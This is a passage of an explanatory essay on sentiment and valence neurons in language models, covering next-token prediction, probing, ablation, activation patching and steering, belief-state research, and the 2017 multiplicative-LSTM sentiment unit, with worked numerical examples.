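# Sentiment and valence neurons in language models, and what they show about learning to predict text

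## How language models predict text, and how researchers look inside them

A sentiment neuron is a single number inside a language model that tracks whether a text is favourable or unfavourable towards its subject. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever reported the best-known one in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). They found it in a small OpenAI model trained to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. The model kept 4,096 numbers as it processed a review, and one of them rose with praise and fell with complaint, although nobody had told the model which reviews were favourable. In OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the team wrote that they believed the phenomenon was general among certain large networks that learn to predict the next step of their input. If so, much larger models, which learn from novels, letters and arguments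 as well as reviews, might build extensive machinery for modelling what a writer feels.

### Predicting the next token

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given what came before. These pieces, called tokens, are single bytes (roughly, characters) in the 2017 model and words or fragments of words in most later ones.

A sentence that begins "The soup was cold and the waiter was" could continue with "rude" or "charming". A model might give "rude" a probability of 1/4 and "charming" a probability of 1/64. The standard measure of how badly the model did is its surprise, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The surprise is 2 bits if that token is "rude" and 6 bits if it is "charming". Each extra bit means the model gave the correct token half as much probability.

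Training repeats this over an enormous amount of text and keeps adjusting the network's weights, the stored numbers that fix how it calculates, so as to lower the average surprise. That average is the loss:

loss = average of −log₂ p(next token | all the tokens before it)

The loss has no term for grammar, facts or feelings. Training improves a model's handling of any of these only to the extent that the improvement lowers the loss. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains that a program can use a model's predictions to compress a text without losing any information, and that lowering the loss is equivalent to making the compressed file shorter.

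A model with long tokens makes fewer but harder predictions than one that works byte by byte, so comparing them requires a common scale. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the usual conversion, which divides the total surprise, in bits, by the number of bytes in the text. A model that averages 4 bits per token, on tokens five bytes long, scores 0.8 bits per byte. The 2017 model scored 1.12, which corresponds to a geometric average probability of about 46 per cent for the correct byte. Giving all 256 possible bytes equal probability would score 8.

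### One running state, or a record at every token

The 2017 model was a recurrent network, which carries a single state, a list of numbers, through the text. At each byte, it uses that byte to update the state, then computes the probabilities for the next byte from the updated state. It cannot go back to earlier text, so the opening of a review can affect a prediction at the end only through what the state has preserved. Radford and colleagues therefore describe the state as an "online summary" of everything the model has learned to keep for predicting later bytes.

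Transformers, the design behind most large language models since, keep a separate list of numbers for every token and leave the earlier lists in place. Researchers call this list the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token and then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write a layer as two additions (leaving out some rescaling), where h stands for the residual stream:

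h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between tokens through several attention heads that work side by side. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), each head assigns weights to the current token and the tokens before it, gathers information from their residual streams according to those weights, and adds the result to the current token's stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information in each token's stream separately. After the last layer, the model turns the current token's stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula then turns the logits into probabilities.

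Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original encoding and everything the heads and MLPs have contributed so far. A researcher can therefore ask what each component contributed. But the search is wider than in a recurrent network, because information about sentiment may be found at the adjective that expresses it or at a later token, and at one layer rather than another. A claim about a transformer has to specify which tokens and layers it applies to.

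### Units, directions and kinds of feeling

A unit, or neuron, is one of the many numbers that a network computes at each step. In work on transformers, "neuron" usually means a number inside an MLP. Units are convenient to study because researchers can plot a unit's value along a text and see where it jumps, but many units respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which networks represent more concepts than they have units, so concepts have to share units. Barez and colleagues caution that this is still a hypothesis about large language models, and that units with mixed responses can arise in other ways.

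We have even less reason to expect one unit per concept in the residual stream. An MLP applies a step to each of its internal units separately, which makes the individual units meaningful parts of the calculation, but no such step singles out the individual numbers of the residual stream. Most recent work therefore looks for directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of units. The value of a direction can represent a concept that no single unit represents. (A single unit is the special case in which every weight but one is zero.) The idea that models represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues list successes and counterexamples, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings.

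Sentiment is whether a text or phrase is favourable or unfavourable towards its subject. Valence is broader and describes how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. The terror of a character in a novel has strongly negative valence even if the text contains no opinion about anything. Arousal is how intense or activated an emotion is, from calm to frantic. Rage and gloom are both unpleasant but differ greatly in arousal, so a model that represented only valence could not tell them apart.

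### A direction in two numbers

Suppose a model has only two units, and a researcher records their values after four words:

| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| great | 5 | 4 |
| lovely | 3 | 6 |
| awful | 2 | 0 |
| dull | 0 | 2 |

The two favourable words average (4, 5) and the two unfavourable words average (1, 1), so the difference of the averages is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). The same method works equally well with thousands of units. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used it, among other methods, to find a sentiment direction in small transformers.

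A new text leaves the units at (2, 6). Projecting this activation onto v means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results: 2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.0. The favourable average projects to 6.4 and the unfavourable average to 1.4, so the new text falls on the favourable side. Unit 1 alone would have been misleading, because its value of 2 is the same as it was for "awful".

The researcher can also change the activation along v and let the model carry on from there:

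| Operation | Calculation | Resulting activation | Value along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | (2, 6) | 6.0 |
| Ablation | subtract 6.0 × v | (−1.6, 1.2) | 0 |
| Mean ablation | set the value to the four-word average | (0.74, 4.32) | 3.9 |
| Patching | copy the value from "awful" | (−0.88, 2.16) | 1.2 |
| Steering | subtract 5 × v | (−1, 2) | 1.0 |

All of these leave alone the part of the activation at right angles to v, which would ideally hold unrelated information, such as the topic. Removing the direction, as in the ablation row, sets the value to 0, which in this model is lower than the value for "awful". Gloomier text after such an ablation would therefore not show that the model had lost its information about sentiment, because the researcher might only have pushed the activation towards the unfavourable end. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*,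 point out more generally that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and they regard replacing the activation with an average as slightly more principled.

The choice of texts can also mislead, because the difference of two averages picks up everything that differs between the two sets. If all the praise were about films and all the complaints were about hotels, v would partly be a direction separating films from hotels. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two concepts, sentiment and topic, to argue that no one can test whether a model separates them without cases in which one changes and the other stays the same.

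### Presence

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's activations. For example, projecting the activations onto v and calling anything above 3.9 favourable is a probe. If a probe is accurate on new texts, the activations contain information about that property.

The probe is a separate program added after the model is trained, and the model may never use the information that the probe extracts. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) calls this disconnect a main limitation of the method, because good probing performance shows a correlation between the activations and the property but leaves open whether the property plays any part in the model's predictions. For example, a probe could detect sentiment fairly well in a network that only recorded which words had occurred, because "awful" tends to occur in bad reviews.

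Probes can beat chance even on linguistically meaningless information, as *Amnesic Probing* (2020) notes. As one safeguard, Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, in which the researcher trains the same probe on randomly assigned labels. The gap between its accuracy on the real and random labels shows how much of its success is due to the model rather than to the probe's flexibility.

### Necessity

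In ablation, researchers remove a unit, a direction or a whole component from a model and measure what the model can no longer do. If the model becomes much worse at completing reviews in the right tone, the removed part was necessary, at least for those reviews. Researchers need to compare the result with the effect of removing other parts, since any damage to a network may hurt its performance. *Amnesic Probing* combines ablation with probing by deleting the information a probe found and checking how the model's predictions change.

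*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) shows how the comparison works, on a behaviour unrelated to sentiment. The study removed one direction at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers could write it back in if it were removed at only one. It then ran the same prompts with a randomly chosen direction removed instead. Removing the real direction suppressed most of the behaviour, but 9 instances remained in one half of the test and 5 in the other. The direction was therefore only partly necessary, although adding it had been enough to produce the behaviour.

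A null result is harder to interpret. If nothing changes after an ablation, the model may not have used the information, or it may have had a second copy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads", attention heads that are normally idle in a task and take over when a researcher disables the usual ones. They cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, so a simple ablation would have shown less than a third of the original component's contribution.

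### Changing the output

Activation patching copies internal numbers from a run on one text into a run on another. Tigges and colleagues pair sentences such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible", which match in length and form, so that whatever the patch carries over should concern sentiment and little else. A typical experiment runs as follows. The researcher runs the model on the "great" sentence and stores its activations, then runs it on the "terrible" sentence while overwriting one chosen component with the stored values, and checks how far the prediction has moved. The usual yardstick is a logit difference, say the score for "good" minus the score for "bad" as the next word. If that difference is +3 after the first sentence, −2 after the second and +1 after the patch, the patch has recovered 3 of the 5 points, or 60 per cent. (Figures above 100 per cent can occur,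 when a patch overshoots.)

Copying from "great" into "terrible" tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the favourable prediction, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary to maintain that prediction. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why neither result implies the other.

Their argument also applies to an imaginary model with two attention heads, one responding to the adjective in a review and the other to the verb. If either head is enough to produce a favourable ending (an OR gate), restoring one head restores the ending, but disabling one changes nothing. If the ending requires both heads (an AND gate), disabling either one spoils the ending, and restoring only one does not bring it back. A researcher who ran only one kind of test would therefore miss both heads in one of these two cases. A circuit is a set of components and connections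 that together carry out a computation, and mapping one usually takes both kinds of test.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model is writing. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as x + αd, where x is the activation, d the direction and α the strength. If lowering α makes the text more negative and raising it makes the text more positive, the direction has a causal effect on the output. However, strong steering can produce activations that no real text would cause. Tigges and colleagues raise this concern about their own steering experiment, but are somewhat reassured because the change was smooth and agreed with their patching results. Joshi and colleagues also mention accurate probes whose directions did not reliably change behaviour when used for steering, as one would expect if the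 information were present but the rest of the network made little use of it.

Even a clean patching or steering result applies only to the prompts tested. According to Joshi and colleagues, it supports the claim that intervening at this point changes the output under the tested conditions, but it doesn't show whether the model can produce the same output in other ways. For example, a direction that flips the sentiment classification of one-line film reviews may not do so for a letter of condolence.

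## The theoretical argument: why prediction rewards an estimate of the author's feeling

Training favours a representation of the author's feeling only if it improves predictions. In theory it should, because we can treat the author's attitude as a hidden cause of the words. A reviewer who dislikes a kettle may never write "I dislike this kettle", but the dislike affects the adjectives, the anecdotes and the advice at the end. A model can therefore estimate the attitude from early words and use that estimate to predict later ones.

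### What the attitude is worth in bits

Suppose that reviews contain slots in which the word is always either "great" or "awful". Favourable reviews use "great" 90 per cent of the time, unfavourable ones use it 10 per cent of the time, and the two kinds are equally common. A model with no information about the attitude can do no better than give each word 50 per cent, which costs 1 bit every time. A model that has the attitude gives the likelier word 90 per cent. It pays 0.152 bits when that word comes and 3.322 bits when the other one does:

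average cost = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits

Knowing the attitude therefore reduces the average loss by 0.531 bits per slot. In practice the model sees only the words so far, not the attitude itself. If one earlier word puts the odds at 9 to 1 that the review is favourable, the probability of "great" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent, and the average loss is about 0.68 bits. That one word gives about 60 per cent of the reduction that knowing the attitude would give.

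| Information about the attitude | Probability of "great" | Average cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1 |
| One favourable word (9 to 1) | 82% | 0.68 |
| Two favourable words (81 to 1) | 89% | 0.50 |
| Certainly favourable | 90% | 0.469 |

(Two earlier words that disagree cancel out, and the cost returns to 1 bit.)

Slots like this make up little of a text. If they account for one in every 200 bytes, the full reduction in loss from knowing the author's attitude would be about 0.0027 bits per byte, or roughly 0.24 per cent of the 2017 model's loss of 1.12 bits per byte. All of these figures except the 1.12 are invented for illustration.

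The reward is small, but it recurs in review after review. Learning spelling, grammar and stock phrases improves prediction much more, so a small or briefly trained model might learn those and never learn to estimate the attitude. The true value of the reward could also be quite different from the invented one. It would be higher if the attitude affected many other choices, such as whether the reviewer mentions a refund, and lower if neighbouring words already made the next word easy to predict.

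### Why one running number can be enough

Write F for a favourable attitude and U for an unfavourable one. Assume that the words are independent given the attitude. In other words, once we know that a review is favourable, seeing "great" in one slot does not change the chance of "great" in the next. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of F against U after n words:

odds after n words = starting odds × [p(w₁ | F) / p(w₁ | U)] × … × [p(wₙ | F) / p(wₙ | U)]

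Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If L stands for the log-odds, each new word just adds its own term:

L after n words = L after n − 1 words + log₂ [p(wₙ | F) / p(wₙ | U)]

In the example, each "great" adds log₂ 9, about 3.17, and each "awful" subtracts the same amount. A word that is equally common in both kinds of review, such as "Tuesday", adds nothing. To predict the next slot, the model converts L into the probability p that the review is favourable, and then mixes the two cases:

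p = 2^L / (1 + 2^L)

p(next word is "great") = 0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p)

This prediction depends on the earlier words only through L. As far as the attitude is concerned, a recurrent network could therefore discard the words and carry only L forward. A transformer could instead use attention to collect the words' contributions when it makes a prediction.

The derivation shows how much information a model needs, but it doesn't imply that the model keeps that information in a single sentiment neuron. The model could represent L along any direction in its activations. There is little reason to expect L to be in one unit of a residual stream, because no step of the calculation singles out the individual numbers. Radford and colleagues' finding that one unit held most of the sentiment information is consistent with the theory but not predicted by it.

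Real words are not independent given the attitude, either. Someone who has just written "great" is more likely to write it again out of habit, so the second "great" is weaker evidence than the first, and "great" after "not" is evidence of a negative attitude. The log-odds still add up exactly if each term uses the probability of the word given the attitude *and* all the earlier words. But those terms depend on the earlier words, so the model has to keep track of much more than L to calculate them.

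Describing mixed feelings takes more numbers than describing a single feeling. A hotel guest may like or dislike the staff and like or dislike the room, which gives four possible combinations. Specifying their probabilities takes three numbers, or two if the attitudes are independent. For six emotions, each present or absent, specifying the probability of every combination takes 63 numbers, while estimating each emotion separately takes only 6. Separate estimates lose information when the evidence makes one emotion depend on another. For example, "disappointing" might refer to the room or to the staff, so a later compliment to the staff makes it more likely that the room was disappointing. Two separate estimates cannot represent that connection.

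### Authors as hidden causes

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) extends the argument from attitudes to an author's beliefs, desires and intentions. In his account, beliefs and desires lead to an intention to communicate something, which leads to the text. A language model is trained only on the text, but most documents come from one person with one purpose, so a single document is more coherent than the internet as a whole. One of his examples begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". This belief is presumably false and rare in the training data, but to continue the text plausibly, a model needs some estimate of what else such an author would believe.

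Andreas tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no author labels. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token recovered the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy. The articles the network generated also fell into the three types in nearly equal shares, as in the training data. When he set the network's initial state to the average for type A articles, it generated type A propositions 89 per cent of the time. The network had learned that type A and type B authors are each consistent, even though it was trained on a mix of articles that contradicted one another.

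Product reviews have the same structure, which is why Andreas uses the sentiment neuron as his first case study of a real model. Reviewers disagree about whether a product is good, but a single review usually takes one side. He cites the neuron as evidence that a language model can infer something about an author and that this inference affects the text it generates. In another experiment he discusses, a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised a model's share of truthful answers from about 38 to 58 per cent. The prompt contained no facts relevant to the questions, so the improvement must have come from what it implied about the author.

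Andreas describes the neuron as representing an intention to express a favourable or unfavourable attitude, which is not quite a feeling. A paid reviewer who hates a kettle but praises it uses the same words as a satisfied customer. To predict those words, a model needs to estimate the attitude the reviewer expresses, and the private hatred matters only if it affects the text. A footnote lists emotion among the more complex hidden variables that his simplified account leaves out. He also stresses that his case studies show only narrow aspects of belief and intention, in models that often failed to keep an author coherent. In one sample, the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, and then remembers that she always made it for them.

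Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the 2017 study, has publicly made a bolder version of the argument. In March 2023, as OpenAI's chief scientist, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". For text, this reality includes people with thoughts, feelings and ideas, and he said, "All of those could be deduced from next-token prediction". He argued more broadly that such a model might surpass human performance by extrapolating from ordinary people to an imaginary person of much greater ability. The commentator Miessler, in *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model*, traces a similar statement to Nvidia's GTC conference the same month.

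The argument that predicting text well requires estimating the author's feeling holds strictly only for a model close to the best possible predictor. In the worked example, a model that ignored the attitude completely would have a loss about a quarter of one per cent higher, and most people would still call its predictions good. Even a model close to the best possible could not recover a feeling that left no trace in the text.

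### Belief states

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, quote Sutskever's remark and call the intuition natural but not formal. Their formal version starts from a hidden Markov model, an imaginary machine that moves among hidden states and emits a token with each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can still calculate how probable each hidden state is. This set of probabilities is the belief state, and each new token x changes it from η to η′:

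η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the worked example, the two states are the two attitudes, and the machine never leaves the one it starts in. The belief begins at (0.5, 0.5). The word "great" multiplies the entries by 0.9 and 0.1, giving (0.45, 0.05), and dividing by their sum gives (0.9, 0.1), the same 9 to 1 odds as before. The formula also covers attitudes that change. If a reviewer had a 5 per cent chance of changing attitude after each word, the probability of a positive attitude would fall from 90 to 86 per cent before the next word.

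Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of such machines. One machine has three hidden states, and its possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The researchers used linear regression to find a plane within the 64 dimensions of the final residual stream where the activations reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the pairing between activations and beliefs and reran the regression, the pattern collapsed to a blob at the centre, so the method does not produce fractals from arbitrary data.

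A second machine emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. Many of its belief states give the same probabilities for the next token and differ only in their predictions for later tokens. The transformer still represented these states differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

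The attitude of a review makes no difference to the word after "The parcel arrived on", but a model that discarded information about the attitude there would be worse at predicting the verdict three sentences later. Training on the next token therefore rewards keeping information that doesn't help predict the next token, as long as it helps predict later ones.

Shai and colleagues acknowledge that their machines were much simpler than ordinary language, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They showed that the beliefs were present in the transformers but did not test whether the transformers used them to update their predictions. For natural language, they expect a full belief state to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could hold only a compressed version. Good prediction also does not require the linear form they found, since they mention a transformer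 with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

Later work generalized the idea. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. By this definition, L in the derivation above is a belief state. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that researchers have found the same geometry in recurrent networks, the type used in 2017.

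*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) studies the case of several hidden causes at once, like the guest with mixed feelings. The researchers ran five hidden processes in parallel and trained a transformer on only the combined tokens. Representing all five jointly would have required 242 dimensions, while representing them separately required only 10, and during training the activations shrank to about 10 dimensions. The researchers then made the processes depend on each other, so that separate representations were less accurate. The transformers still learned the separate representations first and added dimensions slowly. If this carries over to emotion, a model should develop several fairly independent directions before it represents in detail how feelings combine.

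Large models trained on ordinary text show something similar. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), linear probes detected an implicit belief about where a series of numbers came from. Balcells, Lee and colleagues prompted six openly available models with 20,000-token sequences of the letters F, Q and V, generated by 40 hidden Markov models (*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, 2026). Linear probes recovered the belief states, with peak R² values from 0.83 to 0.99.

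Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the models might be using only the last few letters. Their main model's output could not settle this, because on four representative sources it predicted no better than a predictor that uses only the last 4 to 11 letters. So they intervened on the part of the activations that encoded the belief. Patching or steering in the appropriate belief left the predictions about as good as before, while substituting an unrelated one made them much worse. This goes beyond the 2024 study by showing that the models' predictions depend on this part of the activations.

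*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to reviews than strings of three letters are. Jerpelea had one model write ordinary-looking text while steering it, at every token, along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one lasted about 20 tokens on average before switching to a neighbour. Citing *Stories in Space* (2026), Jerpelea compares this hidden variable to an emotion that drifts through a story, except that the experimenter knows the variable's true value throughout.

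A small transformer trained from scratch on the text learned to track the steering direction. A probe identified the current direction 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the steering and 12.5 per cent for guessing. The probe's R² against the ideal observer's beliefs was 0.49, but a probe on a second transformer, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the current direction by its effect on the words, rather than from learning how the direction tends to move. Jerpelea did no interventions, so the result shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it.

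### The objection from word statistics

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. The intentions lie outside the text, so in their view the text lacks the signal a system would need to learn the relation.

Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islanders, A and B, and learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns. The octopus might pass for B in small talk, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only fall back on what B said after similar messages. When a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and needs a weapon, the octopus cannot help. Bender and Koller also cite experimental evidence that models succeed by shortcuts.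 BERT, an early transformer, did well on a test of argument comprehension, then dropped to chance when researchers added items that negated part of the originals, because it had been relying on telltale words. Reviews resemble small talk in that statistical patterns may be enough to predict them. A model might only learn that "disappointed" makes "refund" more likely, along with thousands of similar associations, without estimating anyone's attitude.

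One reply is that the estimate is itself a word statistic. In the worked example, L equals 3.17 times the number of "great"s minus the number of "awful"s, which can be described as either a tally or an inference about the author. Bender and Koller grant that whatever the octopus learns reflects the islanders' intentions.

Andreas agrees with Bender and Koller that a model has no direct evidence of authors' mental states, but disputes their conclusion. The network in his encyclopedia example learned to distinguish authors without labels because propositions from the same author tended to occur together. I find this convincing for properties that leave regular traces across a document, and an attitude towards a kettle is surely one of them. The argument does little to answer the coconut catapult example, where the difficulty is connecting words to objects.

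Bender and Koller's argument still gives some reason not to call the hidden cause a *feeling*. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many machines can generate the same stream of tokens. A model can at best learn from text which distinctions matter for prediction. In product reviews, the distinction between favourable and unfavourable might come from the writer's mood, the quality of the product, or a wish to please the seller. A model can predict the words well without separating these causes if they nearly always go together.

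### Observations that would separate the two views

Researchers still disagree about whether a model forms one estimate that many predictions share or only has a large collection of separate associations between words. The two possibilities lead to different expectations.

The first difference should appear in sentences whose wording doesn't match the author's attitude. "I have ordered two more for my sisters" expresses approval without using any words of praise, while "I had expected something great" implies disappointment despite the word "great". A shared estimate of the author's feeling should become more positive after the first sentence and more negative after the second. A large enough collection of associations might also cover such sentences if they were common in the training data, so the test needs unusual ones.

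After a long neutral passage about delivery times, a shared estimate of the author's feeling should still affect the prediction of the verdict, whereas associations between nearby words should have faded. Balcells and colleagues measured this by making a comparison with a predictor that had access to only the last few tokens.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. If many predictions depend on one estimate, changing it should shift the predicted adjectives, star rating and chance of a recommendation together, without changing the product under review. Removing it should raise the loss on words that depend on the author's attitude, by up to 0.531 bits per slot in the worked example, but barely affect the loss on "Tuesday". If the model relied on separate associations instead, no single change would shift all these predictions together so consistently.

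To test whether the estimate is of a feeling at all, researchers need texts in which the feeling conflicts with what usually accompanies it, such as a furious review of a product that everyone else loves or a cheerful account of a dreadful holiday. Even then, the model might be estimating a character's feeling and not the author's. Telling these apart requires texts in which the two feelings differ, such as a novel with a miserable narrator written by a contented novelist.

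## One unit in a model trained on product reviews: the 2017 discovery

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever set out to find a better way to classify text, not to test whether predicting text leads a model to estimate the author's feeling. Labels are expensive, so researchers had hoped that a network could learn a general-purpose representation from unlabelled text, which a simple classifier could then use after being trained on only a few labelled examples. The results on reviews had been weak. One well-known method, skip-thought vectors, trained a network on books to predict the sentences before and after a given sentence. Radford and colleagues suspected that books were poor preparation for judging reviews, and that the networks were too small to preserve the necessary details.

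They therefore trained a large model on reviews, which are full of people saying whether they liked something, and tested how well its state represented sentiment. It was unclear in advance whether predicting text one byte at a time would produce anything so abstract.

### The training run

The Amazon dataset contained over 82 million reviews written between May 1996 and July 2014, or about 38 billion bytes of text. The researchers divided it into 1,000 parts with equal numbers of reviews and held back one part for validation and one for testing. The model trained on the other 998 parts in a single pass. According to OpenAI's announcement, it processed 12,500 characters a second on four Nvidia graphics processors. At that rate, 38 billion bytes would take about 35 days, close to the reported training time of a month.

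Training made about a million small adjustments to the model's weights. For each adjustment, the model read 128 stretches of text, each 256 bytes long (two or three sentences). Its state carried over from one stretch to the next, so its predictions could draw on earlier stretches. The finished model had a loss of 1.12 bits per byte. Wolfram's download page for the model, *Sentiment Language Model Trained on Amazon Product Review Data*, lists 86,245,112 weights.

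### How the state changes with each byte

The model was a single layer of a multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control what each unit keeps, takes in and passes on. Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016), in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling*, introduced the multiplicative version. Write x for the current byte, c for the stored state (the cell state) and h for the part of it that the network passes on (the hidden state). Each W is a separate table of learned weights, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. With constant terms left out, one step from c and h to c′ and h′ is:

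m = (W₁x) ⊙ (W₂h)

u = tanh(W₃x + W₄m)

i = σ(W₅x + W₆m)

f = σ(W₇x + W₈m)

o = σ(W₉x + W₁₀m)

c′ = f ⊙ c + i ⊙ u

h′ = o ⊙ tanh(c′)

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. The model predicts the next byte from h′. (The 2017 model also used a learned encoding of each byte and rescaled its weights during training, a variant that Krause and colleagues tested too.)

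The list u contains a proposed new value for every unit. The input gate i sets how much of that proposal to write into the cell state, and the forget gate f sets how much of the old value to keep. Suppose a unit stands at 0.6 when the word "horrendous" ends. If f is 0.9, i is 0.8 and u is −1, the new value is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.8, or −0.26, and the unit has changed sign in one step. During a neutral passage, i could stay near 0 and f near 1. With f at 0.999, a unit keeps 79 per cent of its value over 230 bytes, but with f at 0.99 it keeps only 10 per cent. (These gate values are invented.)

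The output gate o controls how much of a stored value reaches the prediction and the next update. Krause and colleagues point out that an LSTM can therefore hold information that is irrelevant now but may matter later. An estimate of the reviewer's attitude is often this kind of information.

The "multiplicative" part is m. An ordinary LSTM adds separate contributions from the current byte and the old state before applying σ or tanh. Here the byte also selects a list of multipliers, W₁x, for the old state, so each possible byte has its own rule for transforming that state. After "no", for instance, the bytes "t" and "w" can change the state in quite different ways, which is useful because "not" can reverse a compliment that follows, while "now" doesn't.

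Krause and colleagues argue that this flexibility helps a model recover from surprises. They compared their multiplicative LSTM with an ordinary two-layer LSTM on a benchmark of Wikipedia text, and its loss was 0.11 bits per character lower overall. At the most surprising characters the two models had almost equal losses, 6.27 and 6.29 bits, but one character later the multiplicative LSTM's loss was 0.22 bits lower. Radford and colleagues chose the design because it learned faster than an ordinary LSTM in their trials.

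### From 4,096 numbers to one

To classify a text, the researchers first replaced any line breaks with spaces, because line breaks had separated the reviews in training and might have made the model reset its state. They then set the model's state to zero and fed in the text byte by byte. After the last byte, they applied tanh to each number in the cell state, which gave 4,096 values between −1 and 1.

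They then trained a logistic regression on these values. This simple probe multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

p(favourable) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁c₁ + … + w₄₀₉₆c₄₀₉₆))

The labels affected only the probe, not the language model.

With 4,096 weights and perhaps a few dozen labelled sentences, a probe can easily fit accidents of the sample. To prevent this, the researchers added an L1 penalty, which charges the probe for the absolute size of its weights:

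cost = error on the labelled examples + λ × (|w₁| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|)

The larger λ is, the more a weight has to reduce the probe's error to be nonzero. The more familiar L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights instead. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Sparsity and L1 regularization* explain that a square is almost flat near zero, so moving a weight slightly away from zero adds almost nothing to the L2 penalty, and nearly every unit ends up with some weight. The L1 penalty grows at rate λ as soon as a weight moves away from zero, so the weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it reduces the error at a faster rate.

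A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose that, without any penalty, the best weights for three units would be 2, 0.3 and 0.1. Let the error rise by half the squared distance from each of these values, and set λ to 0.5 (with half the squared weight as the L2 penalty):

| Best weight without a penalty | With L2 | With L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0 |

L2 shrinks all three weights by the same proportion, whereas L1 subtracts 0.5 from each and stops at zero.

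The two penalties also differ in how many labels they require. Ng (2004) proved in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* that with L1, the number of labelled examples a logistic regression needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. With L2, it grows at least in proportion to their number in the worst case. Going from 64 inputs to 4,096 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the number of inputs by 64. In one of Ng's experiments, the classifier had 100 examples and a single input determined the labels. As the number of inputs rose to 1,000, the classifier still made few errors with L1, but its error rate with L2 climbed towards the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

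Ng's explanation is that rotating the inputs, so that each becomes a mixture of the originals, does not change an L2 classifier's predictions. L1 has an advantage only when the useful information lies along a few of the original axes, which here are individual units. Radford and colleagues found that L1 worked better than L2 when labels were very scarce, and they took this as a clue. According to OpenAI's announcement, the team noticed that the probe used "surprisingly few" units, then looked more closely and found one that predicted sentiment by itself. In Wolfram's copy of the model, it is unit 2,389.

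The surviving weights show that a few units are enough for classification, but a unit with zero weight may still carry information about sentiment. Suppose two units carry the same information. The L2 penalty for weights of 1 and 1 is half the penalty for weights of 2 and 0, so the probe spreads the weight over both. The L1 penalty is the same in both cases, so if one unit gives a slightly stronger signal, training favors putting all the weight on it. The L1 penalty could therefore make sentiment look more concentrated than it is.

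### Watching the unit, and classifying with it

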